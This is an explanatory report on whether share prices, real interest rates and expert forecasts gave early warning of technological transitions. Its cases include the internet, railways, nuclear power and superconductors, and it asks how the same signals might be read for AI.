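In Pástor and Veronesi's model, nobody can predict the bust. The economy adopted the technology in only about 2 percent of their 50,000 simulations. In those, the new firms' shares typically rose and then fell, but across all the simulations, investors earned the returns they expected. The boom and bust stand out only when researchers select the technologies that succeeded, which investors cannot do in advance.

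### Railways and the internet

Pástor and Veronesi compare the model with stock prices during the spread of the internet, using the Nasdaq index to represent new firms and the older American exchanges to represent established ones. The Nasdaq quadrupled between 1996 and March 2000, then fell back to its 1996 level by October 2002. Shares on the older exchanges rose and fell much less.

The model also predicts that technology shares will become more sensitive to the rest of the market. In 1997, the Nasdaq typically moved by about 1 percent when the older exchanges moved by 1 percent. By mid-2002, it moved by 2 percent. This increase is the best evidence for the model, because irrational enthusiasm alone gives no particular reason to expect it.

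The model fits the timing of the internet's adoption less well. In the model, share prices stop falling when the economy adopts the technology, which would date the internet's wide adoption to 2002. But productivity growth had already risen in the mid-1990s. Pástor and Veronesi point instead to a further rise after 2002, when average annual growth in total factor productivity went from 1 percent to 2.5 percent by 2004, though productivity growth then slowed in many countries from the mid-2000s. The model also leaves out large-scale investment in new technology, so it cannot explain the overbuilding of fibre networks. Pástor and Veronesi accept that irrational optimism may have played a part.

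They find a similar pattern for American railways. Between June 1853 and October 1857, railway shares fell by 58 percent and other shares by 34 percent. Railway shares also became much more sensitive to the rest of the market during the 1850s, as the network expanded beyond the Mississippi. But these estimates are imprecise, and a banking panic in 1857 contributed to the fall in prices.

Share prices can follow the same path without a wider transition. Pástor and Veronesi quote the economist Burton Malkiel, who found that most biotechnology shares lost three-quarters of their value in the second half of the 1980s. Biotechnology survived but did not transform the economy.

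Valuations may still help predict later growth. In a study by Colin Ward, described in Marginal Revolution's *Is the IT Revolution Over?* (2019), the ratio of prices to dividends in the information technology sector explained more than half of the variation in later productivity growth. However, long-run growth rates measured a year apart cover mostly the same years, so the data contain few independent tests of this relationship. Ward's central forecast was that the information technology revolution would end between 2028 and 2034.

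### Expected growth and real interest rates

Interest rates may be easier to interpret than share prices, because the payments on a safe bond do not depend on which companies succeed. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, argue that if investors expected transformative AI soon, real interest rates, meaning rates after inflation, would rise sharply. People who expect to be much richer have less reason to save, so borrowers must offer them more interest. The standard formula is the Ramsey rule:

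r = ρ + g/σ

Here r is the real interest rate, ρ measures how strongly people prefer spending now to spending later, g is the growth rate of consumption, and σ measures how willing people are to shift spending between years. Suppose ρ is 1 percent and σ is 1. If consumption grows by 1 percent a year, the real interest rate is 2 percent. The interest rate is 31 percent if people expect growth of 30 percent a year, which is the growth rate Chow and colleagues use to define transformative AI.

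If people expected human extinction, they would see less point in saving, which would also raise interest rates. Chow and colleagues cite some evidence of this among individuals from a study in Malawi, where a new AIDS treatment lengthened people's lives and led them to save more.

A small chance of transformative AI would be much harder to detect. Suppose investors see a 10 percent chance that consumption will grow by 30 percent a year for the next decade and a 90 percent chance that it will grow by 1 percent a year. With the same values of ρ and σ, the ten-year real rate rises only from 2 to about 3 percent. Even faster growth in the first case would hardly raise the rate further, because a bond's payout is already worth almost nothing to people who have become that rich, while it keeps its full value in the other 90 percent of cases.

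Chow and colleagues tested the link between growth and interest rates using inflation-linked bonds, whose payments rise with prices, and forecasts from professional economists. When expected growth was one percentage point higher, real rates on these bonds were about 0.6 points higher. Expected growth explained between a fifth and just over a quarter of the variation in rates. In a larger sample, where they estimated real rates by subtracting expected inflation from ordinary bond yields, it explained only 1 percent. They had not yet completed a test of whether growth expectations caused the changes in rates.

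Other research is mixed. Andrews and Farboodi (2026), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, note that earlier studies found a weak or even negative link between growth and real rates, and that most of these studies used shorter-term rates or different measures of expected inflation.

The American ten-year real interest rate was 1.6 percent at the end of 2022. Chow and colleagues calculate from the historical relationship that this rate corresponds to growth of about 2.6 percent a year over the following decade. They warn against taking the figure literally, but it is far below 30 percent. In an earlier online post, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish suggested that long-term rates were low either because transformative AI was probably decades away or because markets were badly wrong.

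### Objections to the interest-rate argument

A third possibility is that rates would stay low even if investors expected transformative AI. One reason is that people who are unsure about their future income save more as a precaution. In a common version of the Ramsey rule, this lowers the real rate by the variance of growth divided by 2σ². If σ is 1, the rate falls by only 0.02 percentage points when the standard deviation of annual growth is 2 points, but by 2 points when it is 20 points.

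How the gains are distributed may matter more. In a model by Caleb Maresca, described in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), AI raises growth from 2 to 11 percent a year, but the safe interest rate falls to nearly zero. The model allows for differences between households. Andrews and Farboodi explain that AI could shift wealth towards people who own risky assets, while those whose saving sets the price of safe bonds expect to have less to spend.

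Another objection is that economic growth is "not really one thing", as Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) points out. Chow and colleagues discuss a model by Philip Trammell in which new products keep extra spending valuable no matter how wealthy people become. In that case, growth would give people no reason to save less, but the prospect of extinction would still raise interest rates.

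Despite these objections, a very large rise in long-term real rates would be notable, especially if government borrowing or monetary policy could not explain it. The objections do more to weaken low rates as evidence that investors do not expect transformative AI.

### Interest rates in earlier transitions

Jovanovic and Rousseau calculated average short-term real rates in the United States for four periods.

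| Period | Average real rate, percent |
|---|---|
| 1870–93 | 7.8 |
| 1894–1930 | 2.6 |
| 1931–70 | −0.2 |
| 1971–2003 | 2.8 |

Interest rates were higher during the spread of electricity and computing than in the decades between. But they fell steeply when electricity arrived, perhaps because financial markets were developing. The low average for 1931–70 reflects the Depression and the Second World War as well as technology.

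The late 1990s are a better test, because the United States began issuing inflation-linked bonds in 1997. The first ten-year bonds had a real yield of about 3.4 percent, and the yield on new ones rose gradually to about 4.3 percent by January 2000. If σ is 1, this would correspond to a 0.9 percentage point rise in expected growth, close to the actual rise in productivity growth. But productivity growth had risen about two years before these bonds existed, and forecasters were also raising their estimates only slowly.

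The next table gives the lead times of these market signals in years.

| Signal | Arrival | Rise in productivity growth |
|---|---|---|
| New listings surge (1895) | −1 | 24 |
| Share prices fall (1973) | −2 | about 22 |
| New listings surge again (1977) | −6 | about 18 |
| Real bond yields start to rise (1997) | −26 | about −2 |
| Nasdaq peaks (2000) | −29 | about −5 |

Rising real yields and the Nasdaq boom, the two signals that directly reflected optimism about growth, came too late to give early notice. The three early signals were hard to connect to a particular technology at the time.

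### Market readings for AI

High valuations of AI companies show that investors expect large profits, but profits are a poor measure of how far AI will change the economy. Chow and colleagues argue that AI companies might promise to give away profits above some limit, that governments might nationalise them, and that the company that develops transformative AI may not be publicly traded. They add that faster growth would raise interest rates, which would reduce the present value of future profits.

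A fall in AI shares would also be hard to interpret. In Pástor and Veronesi's model, it could even mean that wide adoption is getting closer. If AI shares started to move more closely with the rest of the market, that would be better evidence of approaching adoption than the fall itself.

Real interest rates are fairly high but not extraordinary. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* (2026) compares the ten-year real rate with a range of values simulated from its behaviour up to 2019. In July 2026, the rate was in the top fifth of that range but not the top twentieth, which the lab classes as "mild evidence" of a transformation. Even if the simulation were accurate, the rate would be in the top fifth by chance one time in five, and heavy government borrowing could also raise it.

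In the spring of 2026, interest rates still did not reflect the growth that AI developers in Silicon Valley expected. Basil Halperin, one of the economists behind the interest-rate argument, discusses why in the Mercatus Center interview *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026). By contrast, Andrews and Farboodi cite a study by Wachter and Wachter in which technology firms' heavy spending on AI implies high expected economic growth, though with great uncertainty.

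AI model releases provide a more direct test because each brings news about AI on a known date. Andrews and Farboodi studied US government bond yields before and after 30 releases by Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI between November 2022 and December 2025. Long-term yields fell, by an average of more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks.

Andrews and Farboodi used Metaculus, a forecasting website, to judge whether each release was good news about AI progress. Its users expected general AI sooner after 17 of the releases and later after 13. Yields fell mainly around those 17 releases. If the releases had led investors to expect much faster growth, yields should have risen under the simple Ramsey argument.

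The statistical evidence is suggestive but not strong. After correcting for the number of bonds tested, the fall over the 15 trading days on either side of a release is significant at the 5 percent level, assuming release dates are random within each year. Under a second method, which makes no assumption about release dates, the fall is significant only at the 10 percent level. Over 30 days on either side, it is not significant under either method.

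The releases also came so close together that a typical trading day fell within 30 days of more than two of them. Andrews and Farboodi adjust for this overlap, but they have to assume that every release had the same effect. If each one had permanently lowered yields by 0.1 percentage points, all 30 would have lowered them by 3 percentage points. But ten-year yields ended the period slightly higher than they started. Either the effects faded, other news outweighed them, or the method overstates them.

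Even if AI releases did lower yields, it is unclear what investors learned from them. In Andrews and Farboodi's simplest model, the average release either reduced expected consumption growth by about 0.05 percentage points a year or reduced the yearly probability of an extreme outcome, such as extinction or the end of scarcity, by about 0.1 percentage points. Yields could also fall if AI enriched people who save a lot, or if it improved the government's finances and made its bonds safer.

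A related study by Björkegren found that bond yields fell around releases of AI models whose weights companies kept private but rose around releases of models that anyone could download and run. If this difference holds up, bond investors may care about who will capture the gains from AI as well as how fast it improves.

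## Forecasts by experts and economists

Asking experts what they expect is more direct than inferring investors' expectations from share and bond prices. Engineers and scientists usually forecast what will become possible and when, while economists forecast how much it will add to growth. Forecasts can come decades before a transition, but they are useful only if they are right often enough to act on.

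A leading expert can be wrong even about the next few months. Early in 1879 the British telegraph engineer William Preece called the idea of dividing an electric current among many small lamps an "absolute ignis fatuus", or illusion. Edison produced his practical lamp later that year. Preece had assumed that the lamps would have low electrical resistance, like those of the time, but Edison succeeded with a much higher resistance.

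### The Delphi method

In a Delphi study, researchers put the same questions to a panel of experts several times and show them a summary of the answers between rounds. The experts stay anonymous, so a senior colleague or a persuasive speaker has less influence. RAND, an American research organisation that advised the Air Force, developed the method from the late 1940s.

The best-known early study is Gordon and Helmer's *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study* (1964). They recruited 82 experts, about half of them RAND staff or consultants. Six panels covered science, population, automation, space, war prevention and weapons. Each panel answered four questionnaires, about two months apart.

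1. The experts listed inventions that the world needed and that seemed feasible within 50 years.
2. They estimated the probability that each invention would arrive in various periods. From these answers, Gordon and Helmer calculated the year by which each expert saw an even chance.
3. The experts learned how far the panel agreed, and those who disagreed with the majority gave their reasons.
4. They saw the majority view and the minority's reasons, then answered again.

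The experts' answers usually converged, but this doesn't show that they became more accurate. The median date for the widespread use of drugs to change people's personalities went from 2050 to 2000 and then to 1983 in about four months. Gordon and Helmer had also reworded the question, so the experts may have been answering a different question rather than changing their minds.

RAND later published *Delphi Assessment* (Sackman, 1974), a harsh review of RAND's own method. Sackman examined about 150 Delphi studies and concluded that experts often agreed because of group pressure. Many questions were vague, and experts' answers often could not be distinguished from laypeople's. Sackman recommended that governments and companies stop using the method until researchers had tested it properly, but conceded that the review had not proved most Delphi results wrong.

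### How often the forecasts came true

Gordon and Helmer's panels foresaw organ transplants, automatic translation and a global network of communication satellites. They also expected a permanent Moon base by 1984, and a Mars landing and commercial rocket travel between continents by 2000. Nearly all of the automation panel thought automation would cause serious unemployment, and a third expected social upheaval. But the number of Americans with jobs roughly doubled between 1964 and 2000.

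The forecast closest to the internet is hard to score. The science panel expected a central store of data "with wide access" sometime between about 1975 and 1983. The first commercial databases opened in the 1970s, but most of their users were professionals, and the general public had nothing similar until the 1990s. The forecast was either right or more than a decade early, depending on what "wide access" means. The automation panel's forecast that people would not receive newspapers electronically at home until after 2000 was too late.

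Mullins (2018), in *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, scored forecasts more systematically, using 16 documents from the 1960s to 2000 that looked at least ten years ahead. A forecast counted as a hit if the event happened within 30 percent of the forecast period before or after the predicted date. For example, a 1964 forecast of an event in 1984 was a hit if the event happened between 1978 and 1990.

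By this rule, 11 of the 61 forecasts that Mullins could check from Gordon and Helmer's panels were hits, or 18 percent. Mullins could check only 57 percent of the usable forecasts across all the documents, and those with clear outcomes may not be typical. Some forecasts in the RAND study described things that already existed. The weapons panel predicted a light, rocket-type weapon for soldiers, but armies had used the bazooka since 1942.

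Across all the documents, the hit rate was 36 percent for forecasts more than 20 years ahead and 34 percent for those ten years ahead. These similar rates do not mean that the distant future is as easy to predict, because the 30 percent rule allows larger errors in longer forecasts. A ten-year forecast can be wrong by three years and still count as a hit, while a 30-year forecast can be wrong by nine.

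Different scoring rules can also give different results for the same book. *The Year 2000*, published by Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener in 1967, lists 100 technology forecasts. Richard Albright's panel of eight experts judged that about 45 percent had come true, according to Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder. Mullins found a hit rate of 38 percent for 32 forecasts from the book, which also covered other subjects. Kahn and Wiener had said they would agree with 90 to 95 percent of the list, far more than either assessment found correct.

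### Right about the services, wrong about videotex

Experts can describe a technology's uses correctly but still mislead anyone who invests on their advice, as forecasts of online services show. In 1971, Paul Baran, one of the inventors of the technique the internet uses to send data, forecast online shopping, banking and news. *Forecasting the Internet*, by the Institute for the Future (IFTF), adds that he described personalised newspapers and restaurant bookings. Baran helped to found IFTF, a Californian research group.

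Baran also estimated when people would pay for such services. *Broad-Band Interactive Communication Services to the Home* (1975) describes his 1970 survey of the likely market for 30 of them. He expected the industry to start in about 1980 and grow to $20 billion a year. Under Mullins's rule, his date would count as correct only if the industry started between 1977 and 1983, at least 12 years before the internet opened to commerce.

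In the early 1980s, many experts expected these services to arrive through videotex. Videotex sent pages of text and simple pictures over telephone lines or cable to a television or special terminal, and let users send requests back. In 1982, IFTF published a study of videotex for the US National Science Foundation. According to Pew Research Center, IFTF predicted home banking, on-demand music and a large increase in work from home, and warned that the systems would collect data about people's habits. Some of its other predictions have not come true, such as hundreds of competing lists of political candidates replacing the two-party system.

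| Forecast | Expected | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Baran, 1970 | Market for home services starts in about 1980 | Internet opens to commerce in 1995 |
| Companies, early 1980s | 4 to 25 million households with videotex by 1990 | About 1 million |
| IFTF, 1982 | 40 percent of households with two-way videotex by 2000 | About 40 percent with internet access |

The companies' forecasts come from *The Market for New Residential Services* (Carey, 1991), and even the lowest of them for 1990 was four times too high. The 40 percent figure comes from a 1982 *New York Times* article quoted in *Retro* (barnoldlaw, 2011). IFTF was almost exactly right about how many homes would be online, but a company that had built videotex terminals based on IFTF's forecast would probably have failed.

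Elton (1991), in *Forecasting the Demand for New Broadband Services*, argues that forecasters misjudged what users wanted. Videotex was designed to deliver published information, but many users cared more about sending messages to each other. In the late 1970s, technical experts also expected email to beat fax, because an email needs far fewer bits to send the same text. But efficiency was a poor predictor of which technology offices would buy first. They adopted fax before email, partly because it was easier to learn.

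Elton adds that people who become experts in a new technology often have a stake in its growth. This could explain why Delphi panels are sometimes too optimistic. *Should we trust the oracle?* (1977) followed up with contributors to a Delphi study from 1969 and found that the 1969 forecasts had been too optimistic.

Forecasters also often estimated demand by comparing a new service with older ones that had succeeded. Elton points out that this assumes the new service will succeed too, when the main uncertainty is whether many people will want it at all. Such forecasts can help estimate how fast a successful technology will spread, but they cannot identify one that will fail.

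### Experts against formulas

Mullins also compared forecasting methods.

| Method | Hits | Forecasts checked | Hit rate, percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extending numerical trends | 38 | 80 | 48 |
| Extending trends without numbers | 15 | 37 | 41 |
| Models | 41 | 109 | 38 |
| Scenarios and games | 40 | 133 | 30 |
| Expert opinion | 10 | 61 | 16 |

The evidence that formulas forecast better than experts is weaker than it looks, because nearly all of the expert forecasts come from Gordon and Helmer's study and the numerical trends come from only three documents. Half of the trend forecasts concern the growth of cities, which changes slowly. The experts faced harder questions, such as when scientists would create artificial life, for which there was no trend to extend.

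Population allows a fairer comparison between experts and a formula, because both can forecast the same number. Gordon and Helmer's panel expected about 5.1 billion people in 2000, up from 3.1 billion in 1963. A formula assuming growth of 2 percent a year, roughly the rate in the 1960s, would have given about 6.5 billion. The actual figure was 6.1 billion, so the formula was closer. The panel had good reasons to expect slower growth, including better contraception, but the slowdown came later than it expected.

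In 2021 Jing Meng and colleagues similarly compared experts' forecasts of the 2019 costs of energy technologies with forecasts from simple formulas, including Moore's and Wright's laws. Actual costs fell within the formulas' ranges more often than within the experts', but both methods underestimated progress for almost all of the technologies.

These comparisons favour formulas over experts where a long, reliable data series exists. Experts are more useful for questions that no data series covers, such as what people might do with a computer at home.

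### How economists recognised faster growth

Forecasts about the economy had the lowest hit rate of any subject Mullins scored, at 18 percent compared with 37 percent for technology. More than half of the economic forecasts came from scenario exercises, so the subject may not be the only reason for the low rate. But economists have also been slow to recognise changes in growth that had already begun.

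*Learning and Shifts in Long-Run Productivity Growth* (Edge, Laubach and Williams, 2004) compares the estimates of long-run labour productivity growth that American forecasters published at the start of each year with those from a simple formula. The last two rows of the table show the formula's estimates.

| Percent a year | 1995 | 1997 | 1998 | 1999 | 2000 | 2001 | 2004 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
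| Congressional Budget Office | 1.3 | 1.2 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 2.3 | 2.7 | 2.2 |
| President's Council of Economic Advisers | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 2.0 | 2.3 | 2.1 |
| Survey of Professional Forecasters | 1.6 | 1.4 | 1.5 | 1.7 | 2.4 | 2.5 | 2.6 |
| Formula, using data available at the time | 1.3 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.4 | 1.9 | 2.2 | 2.6 |
| Formula, using revised data | 1.7 | 1.7 | 1.7 | 1.8 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2.5 |

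Productivity growth had picked up by about 1995, but the Congressional Budget Office, which makes economic forecasts for Congress, slightly lowered its estimate of that growth over the next two years. It raised the estimate most in 2000. These forecasts lagged the rise in productivity growth by three to five years.

Economists had been similarly slow to recognise the slowdown of the 1970s. The Council of Economic Advisers cut its estimate from 2.8 percent in 1970 to 2.4 percent in 1974 and 2.1 percent in 1977, but did not reach 1.5 percent until 1979.

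### The updating rule

The formula that Edge and colleagues used moves last year's estimate a small part of the way towards the latest figure:

new estimate = old estimate + 0.115 × (latest year's growth − old estimate)

Suppose the old estimate is 1.5 percent and growth rises permanently to 2.5 percent. After one year, the estimate is about 1.6 percent. Each year closes 11.5 percent of the remaining gap, so after n years the forecaster has recognised this share of the change:

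1 − 0.885ⁿ

The share reaches 50% after about 5.7 years and 90% after 19. Actual forecasts rose faster in the late 1990s, partly because growth in some years was well above the new trend. The upward data revisions of late 1999 also raised the starting point for everyone's estimates.

The formula uses only past productivity figures, yet its results closely matched the professional forecasts, including their dips in 1997 and 2002. This suggests that most forecasters gave little weight to direct evidence about computers, unlike Greenspan, who in 1996 looked beyond the official productivity figures.

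Slow updating can still be reasonable. The figure of 0.115, called the gain, is the best choice if the long-run trend typically changes each year by only about an eighth as much as the temporary ups and downs. Most of any surprise in a single year's growth is then likely to disappear.

A rule that updated faster would not have worked better in the 1990s. With a gain of 0.219, the estimate would have fallen to 0.8 percent in 1997, because the data available then wrongly showed weak growth. It would then have risen to 3.2 percent in 2004, shortly before productivity growth slowed again.

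Better data alone would not have helped much either. Even with revised data, the formula's estimate rises only from 1.7 percent in 1995 to 1.9 percent in 2000. Most of the delay occurs because it is hard to tell a lasting change from a few good years.

The rule has two weaknesses. Nobody knows the right gain precisely, and in one study that Edge and colleagues cite, the range of plausible values includes zero. The rule also assumes the trend drifts a little every year. If the trend usually stays constant and occasionally jumps, a forecaster should respond slowly to small surprises but quickly to a run of large ones.

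Slow learning may also help explain why real bond yields rose only gradually in the late 1990s. In Edge and colleagues' model, long-term rates jump if everyone immediately recognises faster growth. If people learn at the pace the updating rule implies, rates rise slowly and investment booms in the meantime.

### Forecasts of AI progress

In a large 2023 survey, AI researchers' median date for machines outperforming humans at every task was 2047, 13 years earlier than in the previous year's survey. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND study drafted mainly by language models and checked by researchers, reports these figures.

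The same researchers did not expect the full automation of labour until 2116, although this was 48 years earlier than in the previous survey. Full automation requires firms to use the technology, so the time they need to adopt it could explain some of the gap between 2047 and 2116. But 69 years is a long time for firms not to use machines that are better than people at everything, so some respondents probably did not consider the two questions together. Sarma and colleagues also note that rewording a question can shift the answers by 10 to 15 years.

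The forecast date moved by 13 years between two surveys taken a year apart, which suggests that the earlier survey contained little reliable information about timing. A forecaster who uses evidence well should change a date that much only after a large surprise, though ChatGPT's release between the two surveys may have been one.

Forecasts from websites and from models based on computing power have also moved to earlier dates. On Metaculus, the expected wait for general AI has shrunk from about 50 years to about five. Sarma and colleagues consider the agreement between methods a stronger signal than any single method. But the forecasters all see the same AI releases and often read each other's work, so their agreement is weaker evidence than if they had worked separately.

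It is too early to check forecasts for 2047, but some shorter-range forecasts can now be compared with what happened. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, participants estimated the chance that an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Forecasters with strong records in earlier tournaments gave an average estimate of 2.3 percent, and AI specialists gave 8.6 percent. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that standard in July 2025.

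One question is not enough to judge a group of forecasters, and events given an 8.6 percent chance should sometimes happen. Still, this error is in the opposite direction from the errors about Moon bases and videotex. Mullins found that long-term forecasts in general were about equally likely to be too early or too late, so expert forecasts can't be corrected by always moving the date in the same direction.

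### Economists' forecasts for AI

Economists who reason in similar ways still disagree about AI's effect on growth. In 2024 Daron Acemoglu estimated that AI would raise total factor productivity by at most about 0.7 percent over ten years. He assumed that firms would profitably use AI for tasks that make up 4.6 percent of the economy and would cut the cost of those tasks by about 14 percent, then multiplied the two figures. A year earlier, Goldman Sachs economists had estimated that generative AI could add about 1.5 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth for ten years once most firms had adopted it.

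The two estimates use different measures of productivity, but most of the gap comes from assumptions about how many tasks AI will do and how much it will save. These assumptions are hard to check until firms adopt AI widely. If AI could profitably do half of all tasks at the same cost saving, Acemoglu's method would give a gain of about 7 percent instead of 0.7 percent. His estimate therefore depends on a forecast about technology, and it will be too low if AI improves faster than he assumed.

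Economists who rely on past productivity data will change their estimates slowly. With a gain of 0.115, they would move their long-run estimate 11.5 percent of the way toward the latest figure each year. The latest American figure of 2.1 percent would therefore raise an estimate of 1.5 percent to only about 1.6 percent. If AI permanently raised growth from 1.5 to 4.5 percent, the same rule would give an estimate of only 2.4 percent after three years. A rise that large would be visible within a year, so forecasters would have good reason to abandon the rule. For a smaller rise, like that of the 1990s, their long-run estimates would probably lag by several years again.

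## Technologies that gave the same signals and stalled

To estimate how often a signal is a false alarm, we need examples of technologies that looked promising and then stalled, meaning they didn't spread across the economy in the decades when people expected them to. Nuclear power in the United States attracted enormous investment before it stalled, while high-temperature superconductors attracted mainly research.

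### Orders and forecasts for nuclear power

American utilities placed their first order for a full-scale, privately financed reactor in 1963. Over the next 12 years they ordered another 222 gigawatts of capacity, according to *Innovation Pathway Study* (Gillespie, Johnson and colleagues, 2016). One gigawatt is roughly the output of a large reactor. About 45 utilities had ordered or built a reactor before that first reactor started up in late 1969, so most of them committed without knowing what a finished plant would cost to build or run.

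Early use of nuclear power also grew fast, with capacity rising by an average of 34 percent a year from 1969 to 1975. Utilities first added more than a gigawatt in a single year 12 years after the first commercial plant, compared with 23 years for natural gas and 26 for wind. In 1974 they added almost as much nuclear capacity as gas or coal.

Official forecasts rose with the orders. In May 1967 the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, expected 120 to 170 gigawatts of nuclear capacity by 1980. Resources for the Future's *Atomic Power Plants* notes that the high end of each forecast tended to become the low end of the next. Resources for the Future's *Nuclear Power's Growing Pains* reports that the AEC kept its central figure of about 150 gigawatts even after construction delays had led utilities to buy gas turbines.

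In 1972 the Atomic Energy Commission forecast that US nuclear capacity would reach 825 to 1,500 gigawatts by 2000. Gielecki and Hewlett's *Commercial Nuclear Electric Power in the United States* (1994) put actual capacity at 99 gigawatts, and the Energy Information Administration's *Annual Energy Review 2003* gives the same figure for 2003. The forecast was 8 to 15 times that capacity. Even if utilities had built every reactor they ordered between 1963 and 1975, capacity would have reached only about a quarter of the forecast's lower end.

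Utilities pulled back suddenly in the second half of 1974, when they postponed about half of all nuclear projects and cancelled nine reactors, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Nuclear Plant Construction Delay and Cost 6*. By 1994 they had completed none of the reactors they ordered after 1973.

### Costs that rose with experience

Cost was the one major signal against the spread of nuclear power, although the first prices were too low to show it. From 1963 to 1966, General Electric and Westinghouse sold reactors at fixed prices and lost heavily on them. Utilities took these prices as a guide to the true cost and ordered 44 more plants in the next year and a half, without a fixed price.

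The table shows average costs in 1982 dollars per kilowatt of capacity, from a government study that Gillespie and colleagues reprint.

| Construction began | Utilities' estimate at the start | Final cost | Final cost ÷ estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1966–67 | 298 | 623 | 2.1 |
| 1968–69 | 361 | 1,062 | 2.9 |
| 1970–71 | 404 | 1,407 | 3.5 |
| 1972–73 | 594 | 1,891 | 3.2 |
| 1974–75 | 615 | 2,346 | 3.8 |

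The study left out some of the plants that took longest to finish. With fuller data, Gillespie and colleagues find that real costs rose by 440 percent between the first and last of these groups. Wright's law predicts that costs should instead fall as producers gain experience.

Part of this was visible at the time. By 1970–71, utilities' estimates for new plants were about a third higher, after inflation, than four years earlier, which gave perhaps three years of usable warning before orders collapsed. The overruns on individual plants were harder to see. When the plants begun in 1966–67 were half built, their expected cost had risen only 39 percent above the first estimate, but their final cost was more than double that estimate.

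Reactor costs rose partly because utilities tried to save money by building larger reactors. If construction time had stayed the same, a reactor with 25 percent more capacity would have cost 12 percent less per kilowatt. But larger reactors took about 18 percent longer to build, and the delay added about 22 percent to the cost, so the cost per kilowatt rose by about 7 percent overall. New safety rules, design changes during construction and inexperienced buyers also contributed, but nobody has measured their separate effects well. About half of the 61 utilities with nuclear plants bought only one reactor, so they had little chance to learn from their mistakes.

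Costs may not have risen as steeply outside the United States. *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors* covers 349 reactors in seven countries and finds that cost trends varied widely by country and period. Pielke reports in *Can America Build Nuclear Again?* that France built a long series of similar reactors with only modest cost increases. Koomey, Hultman and Grubler (2016) object in *A reply to Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors* that the seven-country study selected its data in ways that hide real construction costs. If the study is right, rising costs were partly a signal about American construction rather than nuclear technology.

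Slower growth in electricity demand also hurt nuclear power, and no signal from the technology itself could have revealed the slowdown. Demand grew by 7.4 percent a year before the oil embargo of 1973, fast enough to double in ten years. After 1975 it grew by 2.9 percent a year, a rate at which doubling takes 24 years.

Nuclear power supplied 21 percent of American electricity in 1993, but customers received the same electricity they already used. A factory owner had no reason to rearrange machines when the electricity came from a nuclear plant, so even a much larger nuclear programme would have affected most industries only through the price of electricity.

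### High-temperature superconductors

A superconductor carries electric current without losing energy as heat, but only when it is very cold. In 1986 Georg Bednorz and Alexander Müller of IBM reported a copper oxide that superconducted at 35 degrees above absolute zero, about 50 percent higher than the previous record, according to UC Davis. Within a year other researchers had reached 90 degrees, according to Physics World. Liquid nitrogen can cool a material to that temperature, and it is far cheaper than the liquid helium that earlier superconductors needed.

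*On The Crest Of A Superconductivity Tsunami* (Pendlebury, 1988) reports that physicists produced several hundred publications on high-temperature superconductivity in early 1987. That March, more than 1,800 physicists crowded into a New York ballroom meant for 1,100 to hear 51 speakers. The session ended at 3:30 a.m. Funding also surged, according to Tweney's *The Woodstock of Physics*. Rowell's *High‐Temperature Superconductivity* (1991) calls the period "unique in the history of science".

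Governments and companies responded to the superconductivity discovery within months. Tech Monitor reported that a new centre in Texas would employ 200 people and start with $4 million, and that the US Department of Energy planned four research centres to speed up commercial use. Some companies paid for university research in return for priority in licensing the resulting patents. These companies clearly expected valuable inventions, but their expectation is weaker evidence than a count of patents. Gwynne's *Superconductivity Surge Mobilizes Lab Chiefs* reported that companies were preparing to exploit the discovery while physicists warned that several technical problems remained.

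Commercial use grew much more slowly. Nearly two decades later, *Physics Today*'s "High temperature cuprate superconductors get to work" found that the leading applications were machines that stabilise power grids, filters for mobile phone base stations and specialised research magnets. *Time* magazine's early report on the discovery had mentioned none of these. Even so, physicists published more than 100,000 papers on the subject in the first 20 years, by some estimates.

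The most closely watched measure of performance was also misleading. The record temperature for superconductivity rose almost fourfold in about a year, faster than nearly any measure of computing had improved. But a power cable also has to be long, flexible and affordable, and the new materials were brittle ceramics. Rapid improvement in one property is weak evidence that a technology will be adopted if another property still makes it impractical.

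Scientific American's *The “Woodstock of Physics” Is Finally Living Up to Its Promise* argues that the 1987 hopes for superconductors are being met, much later than anyone expected. If so, superconductors were a false alarm for anyone planning ten years ahead, but might not be one over fifty years. AI would also have looked stalled in the mid-1990s.

### Audits of emerging-technology lists

Two cases are too few to show how often promising technologies stall, so some analysts have checked old lists of such technologies. The best known of these lists is the hype cycle, a chart that the research firm Gartner has published every year since 1995. It places each technology at one of five stages: a first breakthrough, a peak of excessive expectations, a trough of disappointment, a gradual recovery and finally mainstream use.

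*8 Lessons from 20 Years of Hype Cycles* (Machine Learning Times, 2016), by the venture capitalist Michael Mullany, reviews past hype cycle charts. The 1995 chart included object-oriented programming, which became standard; "emergent computing", which people forgot; and speech recognition, which looked almost ready but took decades longer.

The Economist's *Artificial intelligence is losing hype* (2024) extended this work. It estimates that perhaps a fifth of technologies go through the whole cycle to wide use, and that six in ten of those that fall into the trough never recover. Together, these estimates imply the following for every 100 technologies:

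| Path | Number |
|---|---|
| Fell into the trough and recovered | 20 |
| Fell into the trough and did not recover | 30 |
| Never fell into the trough | 50 |

The last group includes technologies that spread without a bust, such as cloud computing, and others that faded without one, so the share that reached wide use could be anywhere from 20 to 70 percent. A trough alone is a poor predictor of success or failure, since 40 percent of the technologies that entered one recovered.

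Kaivo-Oja's analysis of 151 technologies, cited in *Hype and Adoption of Generative Artificial Intelligence Applications* (2025), found instead that most pass through all five stages. The disagreement probably reflects how loosely each researcher defines the stages, because Gartner's analysts place technologies on the chart by judgement rather than measurement.

The charts are also a weak sample. They include a technology only after it has attracted attention, so they cannot show how often technologies succeed without that attention. Mullany found that the charts had missed the early years of most of the important technologies of the 2000s and 2010s. They cover mainly information technology, and it is much easier for a technology to become widely used than to change the whole economy.

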